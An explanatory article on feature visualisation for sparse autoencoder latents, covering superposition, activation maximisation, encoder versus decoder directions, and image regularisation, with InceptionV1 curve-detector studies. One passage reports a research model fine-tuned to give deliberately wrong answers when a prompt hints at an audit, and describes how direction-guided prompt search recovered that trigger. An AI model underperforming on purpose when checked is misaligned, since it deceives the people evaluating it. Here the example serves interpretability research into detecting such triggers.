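# Feature visualisation for sparse autoencoder features

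## Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Feature visualisation is a technique for finding out what a part of a neural network responds to. It constructs an input, usually an image or a short text, that makes the chosen part as active as possible, and a person then inspects the result. Researchers developed it on image models between 2009 and 2017, mostly targeting single neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes these pictures hard to trust. Researchers can instead target the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity in terms of a much larger set of units. Only a few of these units are active at a time, and researchers hope that each one stands for one thing.

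### Activations, neurons and the search for an input

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called the layer's activation vector for that input. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image recognition in the 2010s, apply each detector at every position in the image, so "neuron" there means a whole channel, which is one detector's responses across all positions.

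Only some activation vectors have coordinates worth examining individually. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that the coordinates of something like the residual stream are not special, because if the vectors are rotated and the weights that read them undo the rotation, the model behaves exactly as before. They therefore use the word "neuron" only for layers where the architecture singles out the coordinates, such as MLP layers.

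Pick a unit and write $f(x)$ for its activation on input $x$. Activation maximisation is the search for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

The network's weights stay fixed and only the input changes. For images, the search usually starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, and takes a step in the direction that raises it:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

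Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that this reverses ordinary network training, adjusting the input instead of the weights. They trace the idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images and recorded which ones made a cell in its visual cortex fire. Because $f$ is not convex, the search is only guaranteed to find a local maximum.

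Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They held the overall size of the input fixed, $\|x\| = \rho$, because otherwise stronger pixels alone could increase an activation. Their networks were small, trained on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starts, and for units in the third layer most runs reached roughly the same pattern, which surprised them. On modestly larger patches, 20 × 20, the search no longer converged to a single pattern. They suspected that the earlier runs had agreed largely because the data were simple.

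In larger networks, such as classifiers of full-size photographs, an unconstrained search tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but has no recognisable content. Much of the later work therefore focused on keeping the image recognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisers, and a year later *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* moved the search from raw pixels to the inputs of an image generator. By the time Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote *Feature Visualization* (2017), the technique was good enough for them to publish an image for every channel of GoogLeNet, a classifier that later papers call InceptionV1.

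### A neuron with several subjects

One of those channels is unit 55 in layer mixed4e. Each run of the search gives only one image, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimised images contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against the unit responding to some curve or gloss that cat faces and cars share.

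Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. A monosemantic neuron can still respond to things that look different. Another GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to many kinds of ball, which most people would call one idea. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

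If a unit that responds to both cats and cars happens to activate most strongly for a cat, the optimised image will show a cat. The image is a correct solution to $\arg\max f(x)$ but a misleading description of the unit, since nothing in it hints at the cars. Tracing the connections between neurons is harder still. Olah and colleagues note that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

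Activation maximisation works equally well on a direction, meaning any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often gave interpretable images, though less often than neurons did. They said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

### Superposition

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons also suggests which directions to look for. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car. In this explanation, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. A layer of $n$ neurons allows at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*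 (2026) observes that, by the pigeonhole principle, the features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store the surplus features along directions that overlap slightly. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so a high-dimensional space has room for many features. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, the readings for others drift away from zero. Elhage and colleagues argue that the benefit of storing more features outweighs this interference when features are sparse (rarely present), because few of them interfere at once and a nonlinear function can remove small false readings.

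They demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to draw. The toy network compresses a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and is trained to reconstruct the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one case it had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to represent them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

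Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72° apart, so with directions of length one, a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ for each neighbour. A negative bias of that size, followed by the ReLU, removes the false reading but also lowers the true reading by the same amount. The two far corners read negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero without any bias. A linear version of the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

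Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with proper neurons in the middle layer. When features were common, each had its own neuron. When they were rare, neurons represented several features each, and at intermediate frequencies the model contained both kinds of neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same possibility for full-size models, where the most important or frequent features may have dedicated neurons and the rest may share them.

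How much of this happens in real networks is less certain. Olah and colleagues found perhaps the most direct early case in InceptionV1. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together. The toy models also predict more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, and the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 does rise with depth, where features are more specific. That fits the hypothesis without proving it, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what carries over from their toy models.

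Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In this example there is no clean direction to recover, because the layer does not distinguish A from B.

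### How a sparse autoencoder works

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train networks without it, find the overlapping directions in a finished network, or combine the two. Bricken and colleagues tried the first, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable, for the reason just given, so the researchers turned to the second approach.

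Finding the directions is an older mathematical problem called dictionary learning. Given a large collection of vectors, the aim is to find a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them. The dictionary has more directions than the vectors have dimensions. Recovering the sparse sum exactly is computationally intractable in general, and an SAE only approximates it. Bricken and colleagues considered this partly an advantage, because the network under study cannot solve an intractable problem inside a layer either, so a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

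To train an SAE, researchers run the original network on a large corpus and record the activation vector $a$ at one chosen layer. The SAE's encoder then computes a number for each of its hidden units:

$$z_i = e_i \cdot a + b_i.$$

These units are the latents. (Most papers call them "features", which blurs the difference between a unit and the property it may detect.) The vector $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction. An activation function comes next and sets most of the values to zero. In the basic design it is a ReLU:

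$$f_i = \max(0, z_i).$$

From the few latents that remain active, the decoder rebuilds the original vector,

$$\hat a = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant vector and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. Each latent thus has two directions, one for reading it from the activations and another that it adds to the reconstruction, and training need not make them equal. In the pentagon example, a good SAE would have five latents for two-dimensional vectors, each with its decoder direction along one of the five spokes.

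Training adjusts all these numbers to make a single quantity small. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, it is the average over recorded activations of

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to each latent's activation $f_i$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

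Charging for strength has a side effect. The SAE can lower its loss by reporting each active latent as somewhat weaker than it should be, an error known as shrinkage. Two later activation functions avoid it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values of $z_i$ for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the number of active latents is fixed in advance and the L1 penalty becomes unnecessary. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$:

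$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and the sparsity penalty is based on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations.

The hidden layer is usually wider than the vector it explains, and often much wider. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, the largest being 256 times the layer's width. They focused on one with 4,096 latents, eight times the layer's width. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.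 About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE did not fire once over ten million tokens.

The two terms of the loss reward an SAE for accurate reconstruction and for sparsity, but neither directly rewards latents that people can interpret. The hope is that if the network builds its activations from sparse features along fixed directions, the sparsest accurate reconstruction should use those same directions. Templeton and colleagues call their loss only a proxy for interpretability. When they replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, the proxy measures improved but the latents became harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify.

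### Why latents looked like better targets

Bricken and colleagues claimed that latents are a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons. They also said that a good dictionary should make it possible to design inputs that activate a chosen latent. An SAE also provides at least a provisional answer to a question left open in 2017, which directions to visualise, because it supplies thousands or millions of candidates without anyone having to name a concept first.

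This gives a testable prediction for feature visualisation. An SAE trained on layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 should have separate latents for the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that share unit 55, and activation maximisation on any one of them should produce a single subject whatever the starting point. The prediction could fail if the SAE reconstructs activations well from directions that mean little. It could also fail for a latent that responds to only one subject, if the optimisation finds an input that activates the latent strongly but doesn't resemble anything that activates it in practice.

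## What changes when the target is a latent instead of a neuron

Activation maximisation can target a latent instead of a neuron with one extra step, in which the SAE's encoder computes the value to maximise from the network's activations. This step involves several choices that don't arise with a neuron, and published methods differ in those choices.

### Objectives and gradients

Write $a(x)$ for the activation vector that input $x$ produces at the chosen layer. For a neuron $j$, an arbitrary direction $v$ and a latent $i$, the quantities to maximise are

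$$a_j(x), \qquad v \cdot a(x), \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a(x) + b_i).$$

A neuron is the special case of a direction $v$ that has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. A latent is a direction with a bias and a threshold added.

The gradient runs backwards through the same steps. When the latent is active, a small change in coordinate $j$ of the activation vector changes the latent by $e_{ij}$ times as much. The network's own layers then translate changes in each coordinate into changes in the input, exactly as they do for a neuron. With $z_i$ again standing for the value before the ReLU,

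$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x} = \sum_j e_{ij}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \ \text{ if } z_i > 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

When the target is a latent, the search follows a weighted mixture of the gradients of individual neurons. The encoder supplies the weights, and the decoder is not used. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applies this method to image classifiers. Each step runs the image through the network and then the encoder, takes the activation of one latent, subtracts penalties that discourage noise, and adjusts the pixels to increase the result.

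With text, a gradient step changes the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and the result usually doesn't match any token. According to *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), optimising embeddings freely and then replacing them with the nearest tokens gives results unlike real text, so prompt searches swap whole tokens instead.

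Prompt optimisation can reach high scores even for random directions. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers of the language model Pythia-12B and searched for 12-token prompts that aligned the residual stream with each. When the prompts didn't have to be fluent, they reached higher alignments than the text found by scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the scan did slightly better. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that a direction means anything.

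But a well-chosen direction can make a large difference. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an audit. When they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, they never recovered this trigger. They then fitted a direction to labelled examples of the trigger and searched for text aligned with it, and the resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. However, they had to know the trigger to fit that direction, and nobody knows beforehand what an SAE's directions mean.

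### A worked example

A constructed case with two neurons and three features shows how much depends on the direction. Features A, B and C lie along (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0), and each can have any strength $s$ from 0 to 1. The activation vector is their sum:

$$a = s_A(0.8,\,0.6) + s_B(0.8,\,-0.6) + s_C(-1,\,0).$$

Suppose the search can set the three strengths freely, and an SAE has a latent for A with decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and encoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Leaving the bias aside for now, the dot products show how much each feature at full strength contributes to each target.

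| Target | From A | From B | From C | Highest value | Reached with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.6 | A and B |
| Decoder direction, (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.28 | −0.8 | 1.28 | A and B |
| Encoder direction, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.96 | A |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic, and its optimised input contains both A and B at full strength. The decoder direction points exactly along A, but its optimised input also contains B because the two features overlap and adding B raises the score from 1 to 1.28. The encoder direction is tilted to be perpendicular to B, which lowers the reading from A by 4% and removes B's influence.

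Adding or removing B then does not raise the latent's activation, so any B in the starting input would stay unless a penalty on the input removed it.

### Encoder or decoder direction

A latent computes its activation from the encoder direction and bias, so these are the right target for anyone asking what activates it. The decoder direction is useful to someone who steers a model by adding that direction to its activations and wants to see which inputs push the activations the same way. In the example, the two directions of the same latent give different results.

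Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, maximise the latent's activation, as computed by the encoder. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, instead use the dot product of the residual stream with the decoder direction, without the SAE's bias and scaling. They warn that their values are not comparable with the activations listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, publishes optimised images for latents without specifying which direction they come from.

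One of Shabalin and colleagues' results seems to show the decoder's weakness. A latent in the language model Gemma seemed to respond to repeated tokens. Most of the optimised prompts repeated tokens, but one of the highest-scoring contained the fragment "shenan", which did not repeat. Shabalin and colleagues suspected that the search had picked a token that the decoder direction makes more likely in the model's output, even though it does not activate the latent. Scoring the same prompt with the encoder and bias would show whether they were right.

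### Below the threshold

Now give the latent a bias of −0.3, which lets it ignore small false readings. With A at strength 0.2 and nothing else present,

$$z = 0.96 \times 0.2 - 0.3 = -0.108,$$

and the ReLU turns this into zero. Moving A to 0.19 or 0.21 still gives zero, so the gradient is zero and the search cannot tell which way to go. A must exceed $0.3 / 0.96 \approx 0.31$ before the latent gives the search anything to follow.

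A neuron with a ReLU has a region like this too, but latents are in theirs far more often, because SAE training pushes them to be inactive. For their benchmark, Graham and colleagues kept only latents that are inactive on at least 98% of ordinary tokens. The edge of the region is sharper with a JumpReLU, because the latent jumps from zero straight to its full value.

The usual solution is to maximise the pre-activation $z_i$, the value before the threshold. Its gradient is the same weighted mixture everywhere, and with a ReLU or JumpReLU it has the same maximum as the latent, provided some input can activate the latent. Below the threshold, however, the pre-activation can increase without involving the feature. In the example, with C at full strength and A absent, the pre-activation is −0.9. Removing C raises it to −0.3, but the latent stays inactive. A search that stalled there would produce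 an input that does not activate the latent. Running the finished input through the complete SAE detects this failure.

Flovik's encoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be positive or negative and always have a gradient. Maximising such a latent shows only its positive end, and seeing the negative end would require minimising it separately. Graham and colleagues report negative scores, which a latent cannot have after a ReLU or JumpReLU, so they probably measured the latents before applying the activation function.

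Shabalin and colleagues encountered the problem when they tried to activate two latents on one token. They added a constant to each reading before the ReLU, so that moderately negative values still gave a gradient, and combined the results $u$ and $w$ as $(u^{0.1} + w^{0.1})^{10}$. This formula strongly favours balanced readings. Two readings of 1 give 1,024, while readings of 2 and 0 give 2. Without a method like this, a search can raise the easier latent and leave the other at zero.

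### Which position or token counts

An SAE reads one activation vector at a time, but most layers produce many for each input. A convolutional layer produces one for every position in a grid over the image, and Gorton trained SAEs on vectors from ten positions per image. Each latent therefore has a map of values, which must be reduced to a single number for the search. Scoring one position favours a single instance of the pattern at that position. Averaging over the map favours filling the image with copies, which suits a texture better than an object. Flovik trained the SAEs on layers that already summarise the image in one vector, so this choice did not arise.

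In a language model, the choice is which token to score. Cardoso and colleagues score the last token of the prompt, where all the earlier tokens can contribute. This caused trouble for searches that build a prompt by appending tokens, because each new token becomes the one scored. If a latent fires only on the word "foo", such a search tends towards "foo foo foo", when better text before "foo" would have raised the activation further. Cardoso and colleagues therefore let the search insert tokens in the middle of the prompt as well.

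Graham and colleagues compared a latent's highest activation over all tokens with its mean activation. When they optimised and scored the maximum, a standard prompt search beat the strongest dataset examples on about 95% of latents, compared with 67% when they used the mean. This is partly because many latents fire on a single token, so even a perfect example has a low mean. The mean is better suited to a latent that fires throughout a paragraph, such as one that responds to French text, but they recommend the maximum overall.

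Where in the prompt a latent activates also affects how to interpret the result. Shabalin and colleagues hand-wrote a prompt about Wonder Woman and legal cannabis, ending in "Wonder-weed", to activate a latent for each subject. Both latents fired, but one fired on "Wonder-" and the other on "weed". Someone who saw only each latent's maximum activation over the prompt could wrongly conclude that a single activation vector carried both features.

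### Competition under TopK

Because TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input, the other latents' values set the threshold that a latent must exceed. We can extend the example with a latent for B whose encoder direction is (0.6, −0.8), the mirror image of A's, with $k = 1$ and all biases zero. When A is at 0.5 and B is at 0.6, the values before TopK are 0.48 for A's latent and 0.576 for B's, so A's latent is off. If B drops to 0.4, A's latent jumps from 0 to 0.48, although A has not changed.

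The gradient never points towards this solution. It is zero when the latent is off, and when the latent is on it is the usual encoder mixture, with no term for competing latents. A prompt search also runs the model on whole candidate texts and keeps the best, so it can find such a solution by accident. The best prompt may then be selected because of something it lacks, which is hard to notice by reading it.

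Maximising a latent's pre-activation removes the competition between latents, but it also ignores a rule that decides whether the latent fires. Alternatively, the SAE's developers can replace that rule after training. Graham and colleagues describe Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, as a TopK design with JumpReLU applied afterwards. Whether one of its latents fires then depends on the latent's own pre-activation and a threshold, not on its rank.

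### What the search can still exploit

In the example, a good encoder direction removed B from the optimised input. A real encoder cannot do this for every other feature. If $u_m$ is the direction of feature $m$ and $s_m$ its strength, the latent's reading is

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_m s_m \,(e_i \cdot u_m),$$

and in $n$ dimensions $e_i$ can be perpendicular to at most $n - 1$ independent directions. With more features than that, some terms are left over. The two-neuron example already shows it: after cancelling B, the encoder still reads −0.6 from C. That one is harmless to a search for the maximum, which simply leaves C out, but a positive leftover is a reward for adding the wrong feature.

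A latent's weak responses to other features matter little on ordinary inputs, because few of those features are present at once, but an optimised input need not be sparse. Suppose a latent's own feature contributes up to 0.96 to its activation, and each of 100 other features contributes up to 0.02. If three of the others are present at full strength, they add 0.06. If the search finds an input containing all 100 at full strength, they add 2, about twice the most that the latent's own feature can contribute.

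The search can also produce activations outside the range on which the SAE learned its directions. In the example, no mixture of A, B and C has a second coordinate above 0.6. If an optimised input produced the vector (0, 1.2), A's latent would activate at 0.96, the same as for A at full strength. But with B's and C's latents at zero and no bias, the SAE would reconstruct the vector as roughly (0.77, 0.58), an error of 0.99, compared with 0.04 for a genuine A. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents are therefore useful checks on any optimised input, and both take little compute.

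Evidence that real searches behave this way is mixed. Thompson and colleagues studied a Pythia neuron that responds to phrases such as "i.e." and "for example". Their search combined several of these phrases in one prompt, as in "ie for example", and reached higher activations than any they found in real text. They regard such prompts as adversarial attacks on a neuron that adds up evidence from several phrases. An encoder also adds up evidence, so the same thing could happen with a latent. These prompts still show the right subject, but they mislead about what a typical activating text looks like.

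Cardoso and colleagues found less sign of exploitation. Three raters judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how clearly optimised prompts showed the pattern behind each of 60 latents in Gemma 2 2B. Even when the search had no fluency requirement, prompts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer (correlation 0.645). Prompts that activated a latent more than its strongest dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable. If leftovers were the main route to a high score, the highest-scoring prompts should have been among the hardest to interpret. However, the raters first saw an explanation and dataset examples for each latent, which makes a pattern easier to recognise, and the correlation leaves more than half the variation in ratings unexplained. Cardoso and colleagues expect interference between latents to matter most at low activations. On that view, interference mainly misleads searches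 that never find the feature, and does less to help a search reach the highest activations.

Some optimised images will mix features because of the SAE rather than the optimisation. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton found that an SAE split it mainly into two latents for single curves and a third that still responded to both. In SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third latent's maximum activation fell while those of the single-curve latents rose, which suggests that the double curve was a flaw in the SAE. Even an accurate optimised image of the third latent would show a double curve.

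A picture with a single subject can also mislead. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that InceptionV1 represents curve orientation as one continuous feature, a loop in activation space, and that neurons and latents each respond to only a stretch of it. A method that assigns a group of directions to each feature recovered the loop as one unit, active at every orientation. Activation maximisation on an ordinary latent would produce a clean curve at one angle, without showing that neighbouring angles belong to the same feature.

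## Images optimised for latents in vision networks

Optimising raw pixels usually produces something close to television static, even with the right objective. Researchers who visualised neurons addressed this problem by making some images easier for the optimisation to reach than others. Visualisations of latents use the same methods, and each method affects what the final image can show.

### Why raw gradient ascent gives noise

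A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights have an average absolute value of $m$. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.01 is almost invisible, but it raises the activation by about $1{,}505m$ when every change is in the direction that increases the sum. Changing the 1,200 numbers in a 20 × 20 square by 0.5 each produces a clearly visible patch but raises the activation by only about $600m$. Real units are more complicated, but they behave almost like this one over a small step, and a gradient step changes every pixel at once.

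Neighbouring pixels often have to change in different directions to raise the activation, so the values jump from one pixel to the next, which is called high-frequency noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain that a network's gradient often has large high-frequency components, whereas natural images contain mostly low frequencies, or gradual changes in brightness across broad areas. The same sensitivity to high-frequency changes makes adversarial examples possible, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small for people to notice.

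Noisy gradients remain a problem with an SAE, because a latent's gradient mixes the gradients of neurons, and a mixture of noisy gradients is generally noisy too.

### Penalties and random transformations

The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the activation. An L2 penalty, $\|x\|_2^2$, is the sum of the squared pixel values and discourages extreme ones. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For one colour channel it is

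$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}.$$

Two 224 × 224 black-and-white images, with black as 0 and white as 1, show the difference. One has a black left half and a white right half, and the other is a chessboard with squares one pixel wide. Half the pixels are white in each, so both have an L2 penalty of 25,088. Total variation is 223 for the single edge and about 70,300 for the chessboard, so it penalises the noise-like image far more than the smooth one.

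Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that penalties and blurring suppress genuine detail, including edges, along with the noise. To preserve edges, some researchers smoothed the image with a bilateral filter. Others smoothed the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail could still build up if it appeared consistently in the gradient.

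Random transformations work differently. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, and the search maximises the average activation over these changes:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \mathbb{E}_\tau\, [f(\tau(x))],$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. A noise pattern usually depends on the exact alignment of its pixels and stops working after a small shift, but a wheel that moves eight pixels to the left is still a wheel. Random rotation has a cost when the unit responds only to a narrow range of angles, because the search then rewards an image that works tolerably well at several angles over one that is perfect at a single angle.

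### A complete loop for a latent

Flovik's SALVE, published in December 2025, uses only a combination of penalties and random transformations. Flovik applied it to two image classifiers: ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them as tokens. The main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class dataset. For ResNet-18, the SAE reads the 512 outputs of the final pooling layer. For the transformer, it reads the 768 values of a special token that summarises the whole image.

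Writing $\phi_l(x)$ for the value of latent $l$ on image $x$, the search maximises

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{L2}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x),$$

where the two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. The loop runs as follows:

1. Fill a 224 × 224 image with random noise.
2. Add a grey border 16 pixels wide, jitter the image by 8 pixels, rescale and rotate it by small random amounts, and crop the centre back to 224 × 224.
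3. Run the result through the network up to the chosen layer and then through the SAE's encoder, and read off latent $l$.
4. Subtract the two penalties.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels of the untransformed image, take a step upwards, and return to step 2 until the fixed number of steps is complete.

Flovik shows three stages of optimising an image for a ResNet-18 latent. The image starts as noise, then develops circular shapes, and ends with objects that have the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

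This latent was the dominant one for photographs of golf balls, and in ResNet-18 each class tends to have one such latent. An image optimised for the network's golf-ball output would presumably look much the same. The example therefore shows that the loop works on a latent, but shows little about whether the SAE has separated subjects that neurons mix.

A better test would be a latent that responds to churches and also to petrol pumps with tower-like structures. When Flovik edited the classifier's weights to suppress it, accuracy on petrol pumps fell while accuracy on churches barely changed. Flovik calls it a tower feature and illustrates it with the test photographs that activate it most. These photographs fit that description, but also fit a polysemantic latent that responds separately to churches and to pumps. Optimising several images from different starting points could help to decide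 between the two. A detector for tall, narrow shapes should produce towers without the details of either class, while a polysemantic latent should produce stained glass in some images and a fuel hose in others.

Flovik also made heat maps that mark which parts of a real photograph activate a latent. The method, Grad-FAM, weights the channels of an earlier layer by the latent's gradient at that layer, then adds them up into a map. In a photograph of a golf ball, one latent's map highlighted the surface of the ball, and two others highlighted parts of the club. On the transformer, Flovik used these maps to check that latents respond to sensible regions. A heat map shows which region of a photograph causes an activation, but it doesn't show which property of that region matters, which an optimised image can help identify.

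### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, which are regular stripe patterns of different widths and directions. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into a list $z$ of complex numbers, one for each wave, and its inverse converts them back. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert searched over this list and gave greater weight to broad waves:

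$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The weights $w$ change how fast different patterns grow. If $\hat g$ is the gradient with respect to the image, written as waves, a step of size $\epsilon$ changes $z$ by $\epsilon\, w \odot \hat g$. Converting $z$ back into an image applies the weights again, so the image's waves change by $\epsilon\, w^2 \odot \hat g$. A wave with weight 10 grows 100 times as fast as one with weight 1 when their gradients are equal. The search can still reach any image, but it reaches smooth ones sooner.

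Zhu and Cangelosi attribute their cleaner images to searching over waves instead of pixels. However, their printed loop doesn't weight the waves, and when all waves are weighted equally, plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels. Unless their code contains weights that the printed version omits, the improvement probably comes from the random transformations in the same loop.

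### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Gorton applied the 2017 method to latents in InceptionV1, focusing on its curve detectors. Researchers had already studied these neurons in more detail than almost any others in the network, so Gorton had a good record to compare the latents with.

The original study, published in 2020, examined ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour or texture. One researcher hand-labelled more than 800 photographs sampled across the activation range of a single neuron. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

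The researchers might have concluded from photographs alone that this neuron detects clocks, because many of the photographs that most strongly activated it showed clocks. The optimised images contained curves, even when the researchers rewarded the search for producing different kinds of image. The images also contained small lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers had not been looking for. They called this "combing" and proposed several explanations without settling on one.

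They also plotted the orientation that each neuron preferred and found gaps where no ordinary curve detector responded strongly. They thought double-curve neurons, which respond to two orientations, helped fill these gaps. If double-curve neurons are a product of superposition, an SAE should find separate latents for the missing orientations.

### Neurons and latents side by side

Gorton's 2024 study covers the first five layers of InceptionV1. The expansion factor is the number of SAE latents per input neuron.

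| Layer | Part of the layer the SAE reads | Expansion factor | Sparsity penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | All of it | 2 | 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1 | All of it | 4 | 0.000005 |
| conv2d2 | All of it | 4 | 0.000005 |
| mixed3a | 3 × 3 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |
| mixed3b | 5 × 5 branch | 8 | 0.0000035 |

The last two layers divide into branches that apply filters of different sizes to the same input. Gorton trained on a single branch to save computation, expecting each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best.

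Gorton trained each SAE on about five billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs, counting repeats. Most positions in a photograph show background and so produce weak activations. Gorton therefore sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations.

Gorton made the optimised images with Lucent, a PyTorch version of the 2017 software. Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalisation step, which changed the network's behaviour considerably. Gorton corrected this before making any comparison. Without the correction, neuron 44, for instance, might not have behaved as earlier researchers described.

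Gorton also collected dataset examples. A unit's strongest examples can all show one subject while its weaker activations come from something else, so Gorton divided the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs at random from each. These examples show how the unit behaves on real images, and the optimised image helps isolate the property that activates it.

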